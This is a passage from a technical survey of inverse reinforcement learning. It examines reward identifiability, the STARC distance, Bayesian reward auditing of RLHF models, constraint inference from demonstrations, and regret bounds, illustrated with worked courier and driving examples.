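These results weaken the claim that the method recovers a more faithful reward without external supervision. The versions that did better than ordinary IRL on STARC needed ground-truth labels to find the failures, and ordinary IRL had no such labels. The self-detected versions did not need these labels and had the two highest F1 scores, but their learned rewards were further from the true reward on STARC than ordinary IRL's.

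Both findings can be true because AUC depends only on the order of the scores and F1 only on which side of a threshold they fall, whereas STARC also depends on how far apart they are. Forcing a wide gap between two nearly equal outputs can separate toxic from non-toxic text more clearly while distorting the size of the differences between scores.

A further experiment fits this explanation. Patel and colleagues kept the number of pairs fixed and varied the share that paired a toxic output from the original model with a non-toxic one from the trained model. In most of the remaining pairs, both outputs were non-toxic, so the true rewards were presumably close and the learner could gain little from ranking them wrongly. When toxic/non-toxic pairs were scarce, failure-aware IRL scored about the same as the standard methods on STARC, or slightly worse. As their share grew, it improved fastest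 and ended with the best score.

### What the STARC score measures

The original STARC, short for "standardised reward comparison", is a family of distances between reward functions. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, compute it in three steps:

1. Replace each reward by a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping or S′-redistribution.
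2. Divide by the size of the result, to remove the effect of scale.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

The distance is provably zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies identically. For other pairs, it gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret from using one reward in place of the other, up to constants that depend on the environment. In tests on random environments, a version that used sums of absolute values for the last two steps had a correlation of 0.873 with regret.

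Patel and colleagues use a simpler score. They take the learned and true rewards for a sample of outputs, subtract the average from each set, and divide each set by the sum of its absolute values. They then add up the absolute differences between the two sets, which gives a score from 0 to 2. As a rough guide, if the rewards were normally distributed, a score of 0.628 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.80 between the learned and true rewards, and 0.850 to about 0.64.

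The original STARC distance must subtract a separate average for each prompt because, in one-step problems, potential shaping adds a constant to each prompt's rewards. The simpler score subtracts one average for the whole sample. Suppose there are two prompts with two outputs each. The true rewards are 0 and 1 for both prompts, and the learned rewards are 0 and 1 for the first and 5 and 6 for the second. The learned reward gets every comparison within a prompt exactly right, and its original STARC distance is 0, but its simpler score is 1.0.

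This matters less if the reward depends only on the text of the output, as the toxicity classifier's does, because a shift between prompts is then a real error. But a higher score may still come from differences that the preference pairs never tested. The theoretical limits on regret also do not apply to the simpler score.

The appendix of *Learning from Failures* gives a second definition, which is not equivalent to the first. It rescales and shifts the true reward to fit the learned one as closely as possible, and reports the remaining mean squared error. This score depends on the scale of the learned reward. For true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and learned rewards of 0, 1 and 5, the score is 0.5. Multiplying the learned rewards by 10 raises it to 50, and dividing them by 10 lowers it to 0.005, although the ranking stays the same. A constant learned reward would get an almost perfect score. The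 table most likely uses the first definition, which gives 0.33 at every scale.

Even the original distance is hard to interpret on its own when researchers estimate it from samples. In a simulated robot arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the correct distance was 0. Noise always increases the estimate. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, with 1.26 for a reward with a second, false target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated true reward.

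### Measuring the remaining ambiguity

A theorem about shrinking sets does not show how much ambiguity is left. Many of the same researchers tried to measure this directly with Bayesian IRL in *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel et al., 2025; published at ICLR 2026).

The reward is a weighted sum of features from the language model's own representation of a text. Each weight starts with a normal distribution with mean zero, before any data is used. Each preference pair again consists of one output from before RLHF and one from after, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the likelihood. The exact updated distribution, or posterior, has no simple formula, so the researchers approximate it with an independent normal distribution for each weight. They split the pairs into five equal rounds and use the posterior from each round as the starting point for the next.

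Bou and colleagues measure ambiguity by the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix. When the weights are independent, this is the sum of the logarithms of their variances, so it falls as the distribution narrows. It fell in every round of the main experiment, which again concerned toxicity and used the one-billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-1B. They take this as direct evidence that non-identifiability is decreasing, and propose that a rise would reveal conflicting data.

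But under their model the measure has to fall. At the best approximation, the variance σ² of a weight changes in each round according to

1/σ²_new = 1/σ²_old + α² Σ x² E[p(1 − p)],

where α is the fixed scale in the Bradley–Terry model, x is a pair's difference in that feature, p is the predicted probability that the preferred output wins, and E is the average over the new posterior. Every term in the sum is non-negative, so no data can make the variance rise. A rise could come only from imperfect optimisation. Contradictory labels would even tend to narrow the distribution faster. They keep p near 0.5, where p(1 − p) is 0.25, whereas confident predictions with p = 0.95 contribute less than 0.05.

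Treating the weights as independent also hides the kind of ambiguity that matters most in IRL. Suppose two features always occur together, each weight has a prior variance of 1, and the data measure the sum of the weights with an error of about 0.1. The data do not determine how that sum is divided, so the exact posterior still gives each weight a standard deviation of about 0.71. The independent approximation gives each a standard deviation of about 0.1. It would have made the courier's separate penalties for alleys and the park look almost certain, even though only their total was almost certain.

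An ablation compared the five-round procedure with a single round:

| Measure | Single round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on preference pairs | 0.760 | 0.752 |
| AUC on single texts | 0.795 | 0.832 |
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |
| Uncertainty due to the reward weights, on single texts | 0.127 | 0.068 |

Bou and colleagues conclude that sequential updates effectively eliminate non-identifiability. In exact Bayesian inference, however, multiplying the likelihoods in stages gives the same posterior as multiplying them all at once, so the sequence itself adds no information about the reward. If the single round used all the pairs, the gap between one round and five must come from the approximation or from training, since each round has 3,000 optimisation steps and five rounds have 15,000. If it used only a fifth of the pairs, the gap reflects the amount of data.

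Log-determinants are also hard to compare between models, because the measure adds up over all the weights and larger models have more of them. The researchers took the log-determinant of −1,285 for the larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, as a sign that larger models make rewards more identifiable. But if the number of weights equals the width of each model's internal representation, 2,048 and 4,096, the typical variance is about 0.65 for the smaller model and 0.73 for the larger one, so each weight is slightly less certain in the larger model. The larger model's reward was still better at recognising toxic text, with an AUC of 0.916 against 0.832.

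The method performed worse on helpfulness, where a separate reward model supplied the true scores. Accuracy on pairs was about 73% for both models, close to the 75% and 77% for toxicity, but the AUC on single texts was only 0.70.

The posterior is more convincing as a warning about unfamiliar inputs. The researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tested whether an auditor could pick out the affected outputs. The variance of the predicted reward identified these outputs with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for the average predicted reward and 0.55 to 0.58 for the toxicity classifier. This may not require any information about the reward, because the variance in a linear model is a weighted sum of squared features and so grows with distance from the average text whatever the labels are. Its correlation with a standard measure of that distance was 0.989,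 so the standard measure might have detected the keywords just as well.

Bou and colleagues also retrained the original language model with the reward from each round. With the first round's reward, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, its outputs were fluent and its toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. They attribute the early failure to a poorly identified reward. But training used only the average of the posterior, not its spread. The experiment therefore shows that the average reward was a better training signal after two or more rounds than after one, but not how much ambiguity remained.

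## When the demonstrator is avoiding failures under a rule

A failure constraint limits which rewards a learner may consider, whereas a rule such as a speed limit restricts what the demonstrator does. A driver who keeps to exactly the 50 km/h limit in town might want to go a little faster or a lot faster, and the driving looks the same either way. Avoiding speeding therefore doesn't show that speeding would score badly under the driver's own reward.

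### A demonstrator at the limit

Let c(s, a) be the hazard of taking action a in state s, and suppose a rule permits an occupancy measure d only if c·d ≤ b. The demonstrator chooses the permitted behaviour with the highest reward and ends up exactly at the limit, so c·d_E = b. Then every permitted d satisfies

r·d ≤ r·d_E and c·d ≤ c·d_E.

Multiplying the second inequality by any λ ≥ 0 and adding it to the first gives

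(r + λc)·d ≤ (r + λc)·d_E.

The demonstrator's behaviour is therefore also the best permitted behaviour under r + λc, a reward that increases with the hazard. This holds however large λ is.

A demonstrator below the limit reveals as much about its reward as a demonstrator with no rule. Suppose some achievable d had a higher reward than d_E. Mixing a little of d into d_E would then give a higher reward than d_E while staying within the limit, so the demonstrator would have chosen that mixture instead.

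Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a small example in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An agent chooses between two actions, such as driving slowly and driving fast. Driving fast gives 2 more reward than driving slowly, the agent also gets a bonus for randomness, and a rule caps fast driving at 75% of the time. The agent would drive fast 88% of the time without the rule, so under the rule it drives fast exactly 75% of the time.

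A learner who knows the rule can conclude only that fast is worth at least log 3, or about 1.10, more than slow. An agent that valued fast at 50 more than slow would behave the same way. The same problem arose with the courier's vases, where comparisons with a careful route set a minimum penalty for breaking a vase but no maximum.

### How limits enlarge the feasible set

Without a rule, the normal cone consists of potential shaping and penalties on unused state-action pairs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a rule adds a third component, a non-negative multiple of the hazard c for each limit the demonstrator has reached. If the demonstrator also gets a randomness bonus, the rewards that explain its behaviour are the members of this cone, each added to a term determined by its action probabilities and the form of the bonus.

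With an entropy bonus, the demonstrator uses every state-action pair, so the only ambiguities left in the reward are shaping and multiples of the hazards. A binding limit therefore restores a one-sided ambiguity that the entropy bonus had removed.

Identifiability up to shaping also depends on the bonus being entropy. If the agent instead receives a penalty of half the squared length of its occupancy measure, and there is no rule, it drives fast all the time. Any reward difference of at least 1 is then consistent with this behaviour.

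A learner that doesn't account for the rule will treat it as part of the reward. In the example, ordinary maximum-entropy IRL would infer that fast is worth 1.10 more than slow, when the true difference is 2. The missing 0.90 is the Lagrange multiplier of the limit, which is the penalty per unit of hazard that would keep the agent within the limit without the rule. The learned reward predicts behaviour perfectly while the rule is in force. If the rule is lifted, it still predicts 75% fast driving, when the correct figure is 88%.

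Without a randomness bonus, no such penalty for driving fast can replace the rule. Suppose driving fast is worth 1 more than driving slowly and the cap is still 75%. A penalty below 1 makes the agent always drive fast, and a penalty above 1 makes it always drive slowly. At exactly 1, the two actions are worth the same, so every policy is optimal, including those that break the rule.

### When the reward carries over to other limits

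People may want to reuse the learned reward on a road with a different limit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ask when all the rewards in the feasible set would produce the same behaviour there. For entropy and similar bonuses, they prove that this holds for all nearby transition probabilities and all limits exactly when the demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant. The demonstrations never do so when there is more than one state and each state-action pair has its own reward.

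The reward can be identified uniquely if it is a weighted sum of known features and no nonzero reward built from those features can also be built from shaping terms and hazards. In matrix form, the rank of the features, shaping terms and hazards together must equal the rank of the features plus the combined rank of the shaping terms and hazards. A learner can check this if it knows the transition probabilities and the hazards.

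The condition fails whenever the rule limits a reward feature. For example, features won't help determine how much a driver values speed if the rule limits speed.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on a grid of 36 cells with two hazardous areas. The agent could spend at most 2% of its time in each area. They used two sets of features, one covering only the 20 cells on the edge of the grid, which met the condition, and one covering every cell, which did not. The table gives the loss under the true reward, including the randomness bonus, for an agent trained on each learned reward.

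| Did the learner know the limits? | Cells with a reward feature | Loss with the limits | Loss without the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Edge | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Yes | All | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| No | Edge | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| No | All | 0.01 | 0.59 |

Among the learners that did not know the limits, the one with more features did ten times better in the original setting but twice as badly in the new one. Its extra features let it represent the limits as penalties, which remained after the limits were removed. These learners had the demonstrator's exact occupancy measure, so a shortage of data did not cause the errors.

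### Inferring the rule instead of the reward

In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, researchers usually assume the reward is known and infer the rule. They do this because many combinations of reward and rule fit the same demonstrations, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. A typical algorithm finds the best policy under its current guess at the rule, forbids something that this policy does and the demonstrator doesn't, and repeats.

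Constraints are inferred from the reward a demonstrator gave up. If an optimal demonstrator didn't take a shortcut that would have earned more, something on the shortcut must be forbidden. Avoiding a detour that would have earned less doesn't show whether anything on it is forbidden, because an optimal demonstrator would have avoided it anyway.

The maximum-entropy version quantifies this. Suppose three routes have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and the demonstrator takes the middle one. With no rule, the probability of that choice is e²/(e³ + e² + e), or about 24%. Forbidding the best route raises it to 73%, and forbidding the worst route as well raises it to 100%. Maximising the likelihood alone therefore always means forbidding everything the demonstrator didn't do. To prevent this, Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry applied a fixed penalty for each prohibition. In the example, the first prohibition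 raises the log-likelihood by 1.09 and the second by 0.31, so a penalty of 0.5 keeps the first and drops the second. The researcher chooses the penalty, much like the margin in maximum-margin IRL.

Even then, several rules can fit the same demonstrations. For example, a wall of forbidden cells one cell thick explains a detour as well as a wall three cells thick.

### Forbidden or heavily penalised

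A large enough penalty produces the same behaviour as a prohibition. For example, one comparison method in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a forbidden action a reward of minus infinity. Finite penalties are easier to learn, but they can fail when the environment changes.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two paths, one of which crosses an unsafe state. The demonstrator takes the other path, although it earns less. A learner can explain this by forbidding the unsafe state or by giving it a penalty of more than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, the numbers are:

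| | Path through the unsafe state | Safe path |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 2 | 1 |
| Original reward with the penalty | 0.5 | 1 |
| New reward | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| New reward with the penalty | 1 | 0.5 |

In the new environment, an agent with the penalty takes the unsafe path, and an agent with the prohibition does not. Yue and colleagues prove that a learned prohibition keeps the agent away from any state-action pair that breaks the rule in both environments, and they give conditions under which a learned penalty fails to. If the rule allows a small amount of hazard, the guarantee for prohibitions disappears too, because an agent can stay within the limit by making hazardous visits rare or late.

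Experiments in four small grids confirmed the difference. The reward for reaching the goal rose from 1 in the original grids to between 2 and 15 in the new ones, and the agent's moves became more random. Agents with learned penalties broke the rule in the new grids, while those with learned prohibitions obeyed it and earned about as much as the demonstrator.

Prohibitions may take more data to learn than penalties. Yue and colleagues' upper bound on the number of samples is larger for prohibitions by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 for a discount factor γ of 0.9. A larger upper bound doesn't prove that more data are necessary, but penalties also converged faster in the experiments.

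All four grids did contain a prohibition, so these results don't show that a learner should always infer one. If the unsafe state had instead carried a penalty of 1.5, crossing it in the new environment would have been the right decision, and the learner that inferred a prohibition would have lost reward. The original demonstrations fit both explanations, so choosing between them requires an assumption about the demonstrator.

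More tasks can test that assumption. If the demonstrator refuses the unsafe path when it gives 20 more reward, the penalty is at least 20. If the demonstrator takes the path when it gives 30 more, the path was not forbidden. No finite set of refusals can rule out a penalty slightly larger than the largest extra reward refused so far.

Prohibitions have their own problem when the dynamics change. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that a learner can't use safe demonstrations to distinguish states where failure has happened from states where it has become inevitable. A demonstrator who never fails also never enters a state from which failure is certain, so forbidding those states too doesn't change the best permitted behaviour. They prove that an idealised learner with an entropy bonus recovers the larger set, which contains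 both kinds of state.

Suppose a van travels at 20 metres per second towards a wall and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 40 metres to stop, so the learned rule forbids being closer to the wall than that at this speed. The same rule would make a van with better brakes that can stop in 25 metres too cautious, and would let a van that needs 50 metres get too close to stop in time.

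### Demonstrators with different aims

When neither the reward nor the rule is known, a learner has to infer both from the same demonstrations. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) splits the demonstrator's overall reward into a task reward and a remainder that acts as a soft constraint, and reuses this constraint in new tasks. But moving any function from one part to the other leaves the total unchanged, so the demonstrations don't determine the split without further assumptions.

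Demonstrators who want different things can provide some of the missing evidence. A hiker who likes grass may avoid a patch of water just because they dislike it, but if a hiker who likes rocks also goes out of the way to avoid it, a shared prohibition becomes more plausible. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to unlabelled routes from several types of demonstrator. Its algorithm estimates which type produced each route, fits reward weights for each type by maximum-entropy IRL, and forbids the unvisited cells whose prohibition most improves the likelihood of all the routes. It stops when the improvement per route falls below a threshold.

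On a grid of 25 cells, the inferred rule had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. If each cell is marked as either forbidden or allowed, an error of 0.027 means less than one wrong cell on average, and 0.25 means about six.

The different aims explain little of this improvement. When Shah and colleagues ran the algorithm with a single type of demonstrator on the same mixed data, the error was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 with two types. The standard deviation across runs was over 0.03 in both cases. The algorithm also forbade some harmless cells that neither type had visited.

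It also does not establish how much anyone dislikes water. It learned negative weights for water and also forbade water cells. Once every water cell is forbidden, no permitted route contains water, so the weights no longer affect the probability of any route. Their final values depend on how training went before the prohibitions were added.

### What caution reveals about catastrophes

A demonstrator who reliably avoids a disaster doesn't show how bad it would be. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, look instead at how much effort people put into avoiding disasters. An operator who slows a robot down near a person gives up time, and the amount of time is evidence of how much the operator fears an accident.

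The environment is a four-by-six grid with a cliff along one side. For each move, the player chooses a direction and a level of care c. The move goes in the chosen direction with probability 1 − 2^(−c), and each level of care adds the same penalty.

The level of care a player chooses at a single step next to the cliff can measure how bad they think a fall is. Suppose each extra level of care reduces reward by 1, a fall reduces it by L, and a quarter of slips end over the cliff. At level 5, the chance of a slip is 1/32. Moving up to level 6 would halve that chance and reduce the average loss from falls by L/256, so a player who stays at level 5 must think L is at most 256. Moving up from level 4 reduced the average loss by L/128, so the player must also think L is at least 128. This determines L to within a factor of two without anyone falling. If the player chose the highest of their 14 levels,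 we could infer a minimum for L but no maximum.

Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL learns much less from the same kind of player. If the probability of an action falls exponentially with its loss, a player steps off a cliff with a penalty of 15 about once in 3.3 million choices, and off one with a penalty of 30 about once in 10 trillion. Ten thousand attempts would probably include no falls from either cliff. When Hanslope and Aitchison gave a maximum-entropy method 10,000 attempts without care levels, it found the cliff but greatly underestimated the penalty. With care levels, their method learned a severe penalty from 100 attempts by a computer player, and a variant did so from ten attempts by a human.

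The human was one of the researchers and knew the game well, and the learned rewards varied considerably from cell to cell. The result for the computer player also needs care, because the learner inferred action costs as well as state rewards and maximized the margin with rewards capped at 1,000. The cap therefore set the size of the largest reward, and only its size relative to the other rewards is evidence about the cliff.

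How much care a person takes also depends on what they believe. A nervous operator who overestimates the chance of an accident will look like one who thinks the accident would be terrible. If a rule requires care, the evidence weakens in the same way as for the driver at the speed limit. When the rule sets a minimum of level 5, a player's choice of level 5 shows only that L is at most 256, while a choice of level 7 still shows that L is between 512 and 1,024.

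### When labelled failures settle the matter

A label that means "forbidden" tells us that the failed route breaks the rule, so c·d_F > b. Like the courier's insurance rule, it places no condition on r. In the speed example, driving fast all day is forbidden. Treating this as a failure constraint would require slow driving to be worth at least as much as fast driving. But the driver's behaviour shows that fast driving is worth at least 1.10 more, so no reward could satisfy both conditions.

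Labels of this kind are more useful for finding the rule. If the reward is known and the demonstrator is optimal, labeling a route as forbidden adds little when that route has a higher reward than the one taken, because the demonstrator would have chosen it if it were allowed. The label does add information when the forbidden route has a lower reward. For example, if a private yard was never on the quickest route, only a label can show that it is out of bounds, which matters once a new delivery makes the yard a shortcut.

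A label on a whole route still doesn't show which part broke the rule. Liu and colleagues describe methods from control theory that require every safe route to satisfy the rule and every unsafe one to break it somewhere. If the rule concerns single cells, and safe routes have crossed nine of the ten cells on a forbidden route, the tenth must be forbidden. In the van example, every route that enters the zone where a crash is inevitable also ends in a crash, so labels on whole routes can't separate the states in that zone from the crash itself. A more detailed label that marks the moment of impact can separate them.

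When real violations are too dangerous to collect, a learner can generate artificial ones. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) learn a model of the dynamics from safe demonstrations, use it to find nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward, and treat that behaviour as forbidden. They also infer a boundary where a demonstrator stops short of an available gain. In simulated robot tasks, this produced safer behaviour than earlier methods that learn from recorded data. But the quality of the artificial failures depends on the accuracy of the assumed reward and the learned dynamics. If the demonstrator avoided a shortcut because it was unpleasant, and the assumed reward omits this, the method will forbid the shortcut.

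To find out how much the driver values speed, the learner needs a comparison that ignores the speed limit. Suppose that on one day the driver delivers ten parcels, each worth 1, and drives fast 75% of the time. On another day, the driver drives fast all the time but delivers only nine. If the driver would prefer the first day even with no speed limit, then 10 + 0.75v ≥ 9 + v, where v is the value of driving fast all day, so v is at most 4. The learner could not have found this maximum by watching the driver keep to the limit, however long it watched. If the driver prefers the first day only because the second would bring a fine, the comparison gives no such maximum.

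## What the restricted set guarantees about a trained policy

A dispatcher who labels a courier's failures usually wants better routes, not just a description of the reward. The constraints can guarantee something about those routes. Let C be the set of rewards that satisfy every constraint, and suppose it contains the true reward. Then, for any policy,

regret under the true reward ≤ largest regret under any reward in C.

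*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) builds a general method on this inequality. The bound is useful only if the true reward is in C, the rewards in C don't disagree much about the policies the learner might choose, and the learner accounts for the remaining disagreement when choosing its policy.

### How the true reward drops out of the set

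A hard constraint removes rewards permanently, so a single wrong label can remove the true one. With true weights of (1, −4) on packages and broken vases, a route with features (8, 1) is worth 4 and the success E is worth 3. If the dispatcher mistakenly marks (8, 1) as the failure, the constraint keeps only rewards under which a broken vase outweighs at least five packages, which excludes the true weights. Later labels may contradict this one, but they cannot restore (1, −4).

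The risk that at least one label is wrong grows quickly with the number of labels. If each of 100 labels has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, all of them are right with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 500 labels, the probability is below 1%. For all 100 labels to be right with 95% probability, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 2,000. Real errors are often not independent, since a rater who misunderstands the task tends to make the same mistake repeatedly. These mistakes are consistent with each other, which makes them harder to detect.

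As the courier example showed, too large a margin can exclude the true reward even when the label is correct. Using the same margin for every failure increases this risk. With the true weights scaled to length 1, a margin of 0.5 keeps the true reward for the failure at (5, 2) but excludes it for the one at (6, 1), where E leads by only 0.24. A common margin therefore does the most harm on close comparisons like the second, which are more informative when labeled correctly.

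Missing features have the same effect. Suppose the dispatcher also dislikes late deliveries, so each hour of delay lowers a route's value by 2, and the courier finishes the route (8, 1) an hour late. The route's true value is then 2, so the dispatcher is right to call it worse than E. A learner that records only packages and vases again concludes that a vase is worth at least five packages. More careful labelling would not help, and these two labels don't contradict the earlier ones.

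Kim and colleagues rule out all these cases by assuming that their constraints are consistent with the rewards they hope to keep.

Soft likelihoods make rewards less probable instead of removing them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the mistaken label on (8, 1) has probability 27% if the weights are (1, −4) and 73% if they are (1, −6). The label therefore multiplies the odds of (1, −6) over (1, −4) by about 2.7. A correct judgement of the same pair cancels this exactly, whereas two opposite hard constraints would leave only rewards that score the two routes equally.

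The guarantee, however, becomes probabilistic. It depends on the prior and on the model of the rater's errors. Because no reward is ever ruled out, the worst case over all possible rewards doesn't improve.

A compromise is to keep every reward that violates at most a few hard constraints. With 100 labels and a 1% error rate, allowing up to three violations gives the true reward a 98% chance of staying in the set, compared with 37% if none are allowed. But the resulting set is larger and generally not convex, so it is harder to search.

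### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Most learners combine failures with demonstrations, so a wrong assumption about how the demonstrator behaves can also mislead them. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows which errors each standard assumption tolerates when data are unlimited.

The assumption that the demonstrator is optimal allows for no mistakes, even if the goal is only to learn which policies are optimal. The softmax rule based on optimal values recovers the right optimal policies whenever the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever causes the mistakes. For example, a demonstrator who takes the best of three actions 40% of the time and the others 35% and 25% of the time meets this condition.

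Maximum entropy does not offer the same protection, because a demonstrator who values randomness may prefer a worse action that leaves more options open. A learner that assumes maximum entropy can misjudge how much the demonstrator values randomness and still recover the full ranking of policies, but its other assumptions about the demonstrator must be correct. Limiting the reward to a weighted sum of features changes these results very little.

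In these results, even a slightly wrong ranking counts as a complete failure. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error with STARC instead, and proves that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what Skalse and Abate had supposed in their earlier paper. However small the mistake in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, a reward that fits the behaviour can be at a STARC distance of about 0.5 from the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60° between the standardised rewards.

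The van that moves between town and the depot shows why. Suppose the true discount factor is 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.89. The learner can then add V(s) − 0.89 E[V(s′)] to the reward without changing the behaviour it predicts. For anyone who plans with the correct factor, this leaves an extra reward of 0.01 E[V(s′)] at each step. If the potential V is 1,000 at the depot and 0 in town, every step that ends at the depot earns an extra 10, which is far more than the reward of 1 for delivering.

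This example needs a potential 100 times the most the courier can earn in total. If the learner limited potentials to between −10 and 10, the extra reward would be at most 0.1 in size. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards may avoid their negative results, but only if the true reward is among those that remain.

They also prove that a small error in the observed policy can produce the largest possible STARC distance. Suppose a softmax demonstrator with temperature 1 chooses between two roads. If the main road is worth 0.01 more, the demonstrator takes it 50.25% of the time, and if it is worth 0.01 less, 49.75%. Misjudging the frequency by half a percentage point therefore reverses the ranking. STARC ignores scale, so it treats this as a complete reversal of the reward, although choosing the wrong road would lose only 0.01 in reward. This is a bigger problem for learning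 what the demonstrator prefers than for finding a policy with low regret.

Failure constraints don't require a model of the demonstrator, but computing the feature expectations requires a discount factor. A slightly wrong factor slightly changes the difference vector, which tilts the boundary. The true reward still satisfies the constraint if the gap in return between success and failure is larger than the resulting change in that gap, so close comparisons are again the most sensitive to error.

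### From an error in the reward to regret

Suppose that the true reward r* is still in the set and the learner picks another member, r̂. If the two differ by at most δ for every state and action, the regret is at most 2δ.

Let d* be the occupancy measure of the best policy under r*, and d̂ that of the best policy under r̂. The regret is

r*·(d* − d̂) = (r* − r̂)·d* + r̂·(d* − d̂) + (r̂ − r*)·d̂.

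The shares in an occupancy measure add up to 1, so the first and last terms are averages of errors that are each at most δ. The middle term is at most zero, because d̂ is the best choice under r̂. The three terms therefore add up to at most 2δ.

The bound cannot be improved in general. If the main road is worth 0.6 and the back road 0.4, a learner with errors of 0.1 may estimate both at 0.5. It may then choose the back road and lose 0.2. For ordinary discounted totals, the bound becomes 2δ/(1 − γ), or 20δ when γ = 0.9.

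A large error in the learned reward can still be harmless. In the bridge example, the shaped reward differed from the true one by as much as 2, so the bound on regret is 4, but the actual regret was zero. The learner can get a tighter bound by adding the potential shaping that brings the two rewards closest together.

### Why a good fit to the data is not enough

The proof needs a limit on the error for every state and action, but training usually controls only the average error on the data. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a shortcut through a private yard makes up 0.1% of the data. The average error can then be 0.001 even if the error is 1 for the shortcut and 0 everywhere else. If the learned reward for the shortcut is 1 and the true reward is 0, the trained policy may take the shortcut all the time.

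If every state-action pair makes up at least a share p of the data, an average error of ε means that the error on any one pair is at most ε/p, so the regret is at most 2ε/p. This bound is reassuring only when p is not too small, but p must be small when there are many states.

In 2024, Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved that, for a given data distribution that covers everything, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow a learned reward to reach that level and still produce a policy with high regret. Similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, as RLHF usually does.

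Failure constraints are an even weaker check, because a reward can satisfy all of them and still be wrong about the size of every difference. In the courier example, the weights (1, −1.1) satisfy the constraint because they give E a score of 3 and the known failure (5, 2) a score of 2.8. If a new route (8, 2) becomes available, the learned weights give it 5.8, so a courier trained on them would choose it over E. The new route's true value is 0, so the courier would lose 3 relative to E, although the learner had made no error on the data.

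A wider choice of routes can make this worse. Under the learned weights, breaking another vase raises a route's score whenever it allows more than 1.1 extra deliveries. A route that delivers 20 packages and breaks ten vases scores 9, although its true value is −20.

The learner can avoid these losses without knowing exactly how many packages a vase is worth. To choose between E and (8, 2), it only needs to know whether a vase is worth more than 2.5 packages. The failure at (6, 1) shows that a vase is worth at least three, which is enough to make this choice even though about 18° of reward directions remain possible. The choice between E and (8, 1) depends on whether a vase is worth more than five packages, and the same 18° include directions on both sides of that threshold. The total size of the set is therefore a poor guide to regret, which depends on how much the difference in value between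 available policies varies across the set.

Staying close to the successful policy also limits how much true value the trained policy can lose. Suppose the learned reward is accurate to within δ on the states and actions the successful policy uses, and to within B everywhere else. If the trained policy spends a share α of its time elsewhere and scores at least as high as the successful policy under the learned reward, its true value is at most 2δ + αB lower. With δ = 0.01, B = 1 and α = 0.05, the loss is at most 0.07. This bound compares the trained policy only with the successful one, so it doesn't rule out a better policy.

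### Picking one reward

Different rules for choosing a policy from the same set can give very different results. Suppose a package is worth 1, the learner knows that the penalty c for each vase is between 1 and 6, and the courier has to choose between E, which is worth 3, and (8, 2), which is worth 8 − 2c. The table gives the regret of four rules. The averages treat all penalties from 1 to 6 as equally likely.

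| Rule | What the courier does | Average regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one reward, here c = 1.1 | Takes (8, 2) | 2.45 | 7 |
| Use the average reward, c = 3.5 | Takes E | 0.45 | 3 |
| Make the lowest value as high as possible | Takes E | 0.45 | 3 |
| Make the largest regret as low as possible | Takes (8, 2) on 30% of days, otherwise E | 1.05 | 2.1 |

Picking any reward from the set takes the least work, and Lazzati and Metelli say that most reward-learning methods do this. It succeeds if the reward happens to be close to the true one in the ways that matter, but it does not estimate how much could go wrong.

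### Using the centroid

The best policy for the average reward in the set also has the lowest average regret. For each reward r in the set, the regret of a policy with occupancy measure d is the best achievable value under r minus r·d. The best achievable value doesn't depend on the policy, and r·d is linear in r, so the average regret is a constant minus the policy's value under the average reward. The same argument supports training on the mean of a posterior, as Bou and colleagues did in *The Alignment Auditor*, provided the posterior is right.

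The average depends on how the learner weights the rewards. Suppose it scales every reward's weight vector to length 1 and treats all angles, rather than all vase penalties, as equally likely. In the average reward for the same set, the penalty for a vase is then about 1.94 times the reward for a package, and the courier takes (8, 2) instead of E.

In their work on centroids, Lazzati and Metelli look for a weighting of rewards that doesn't favour particular policies. They show that the common choice of treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely can make some policies more likely than others to be optimal before the learner has seen any data. Their alternative limits the values and advantages that a reward produces instead of the reward itself. For an optimal demonstrator, this makes all deterministic policies equally likely to be optimal.

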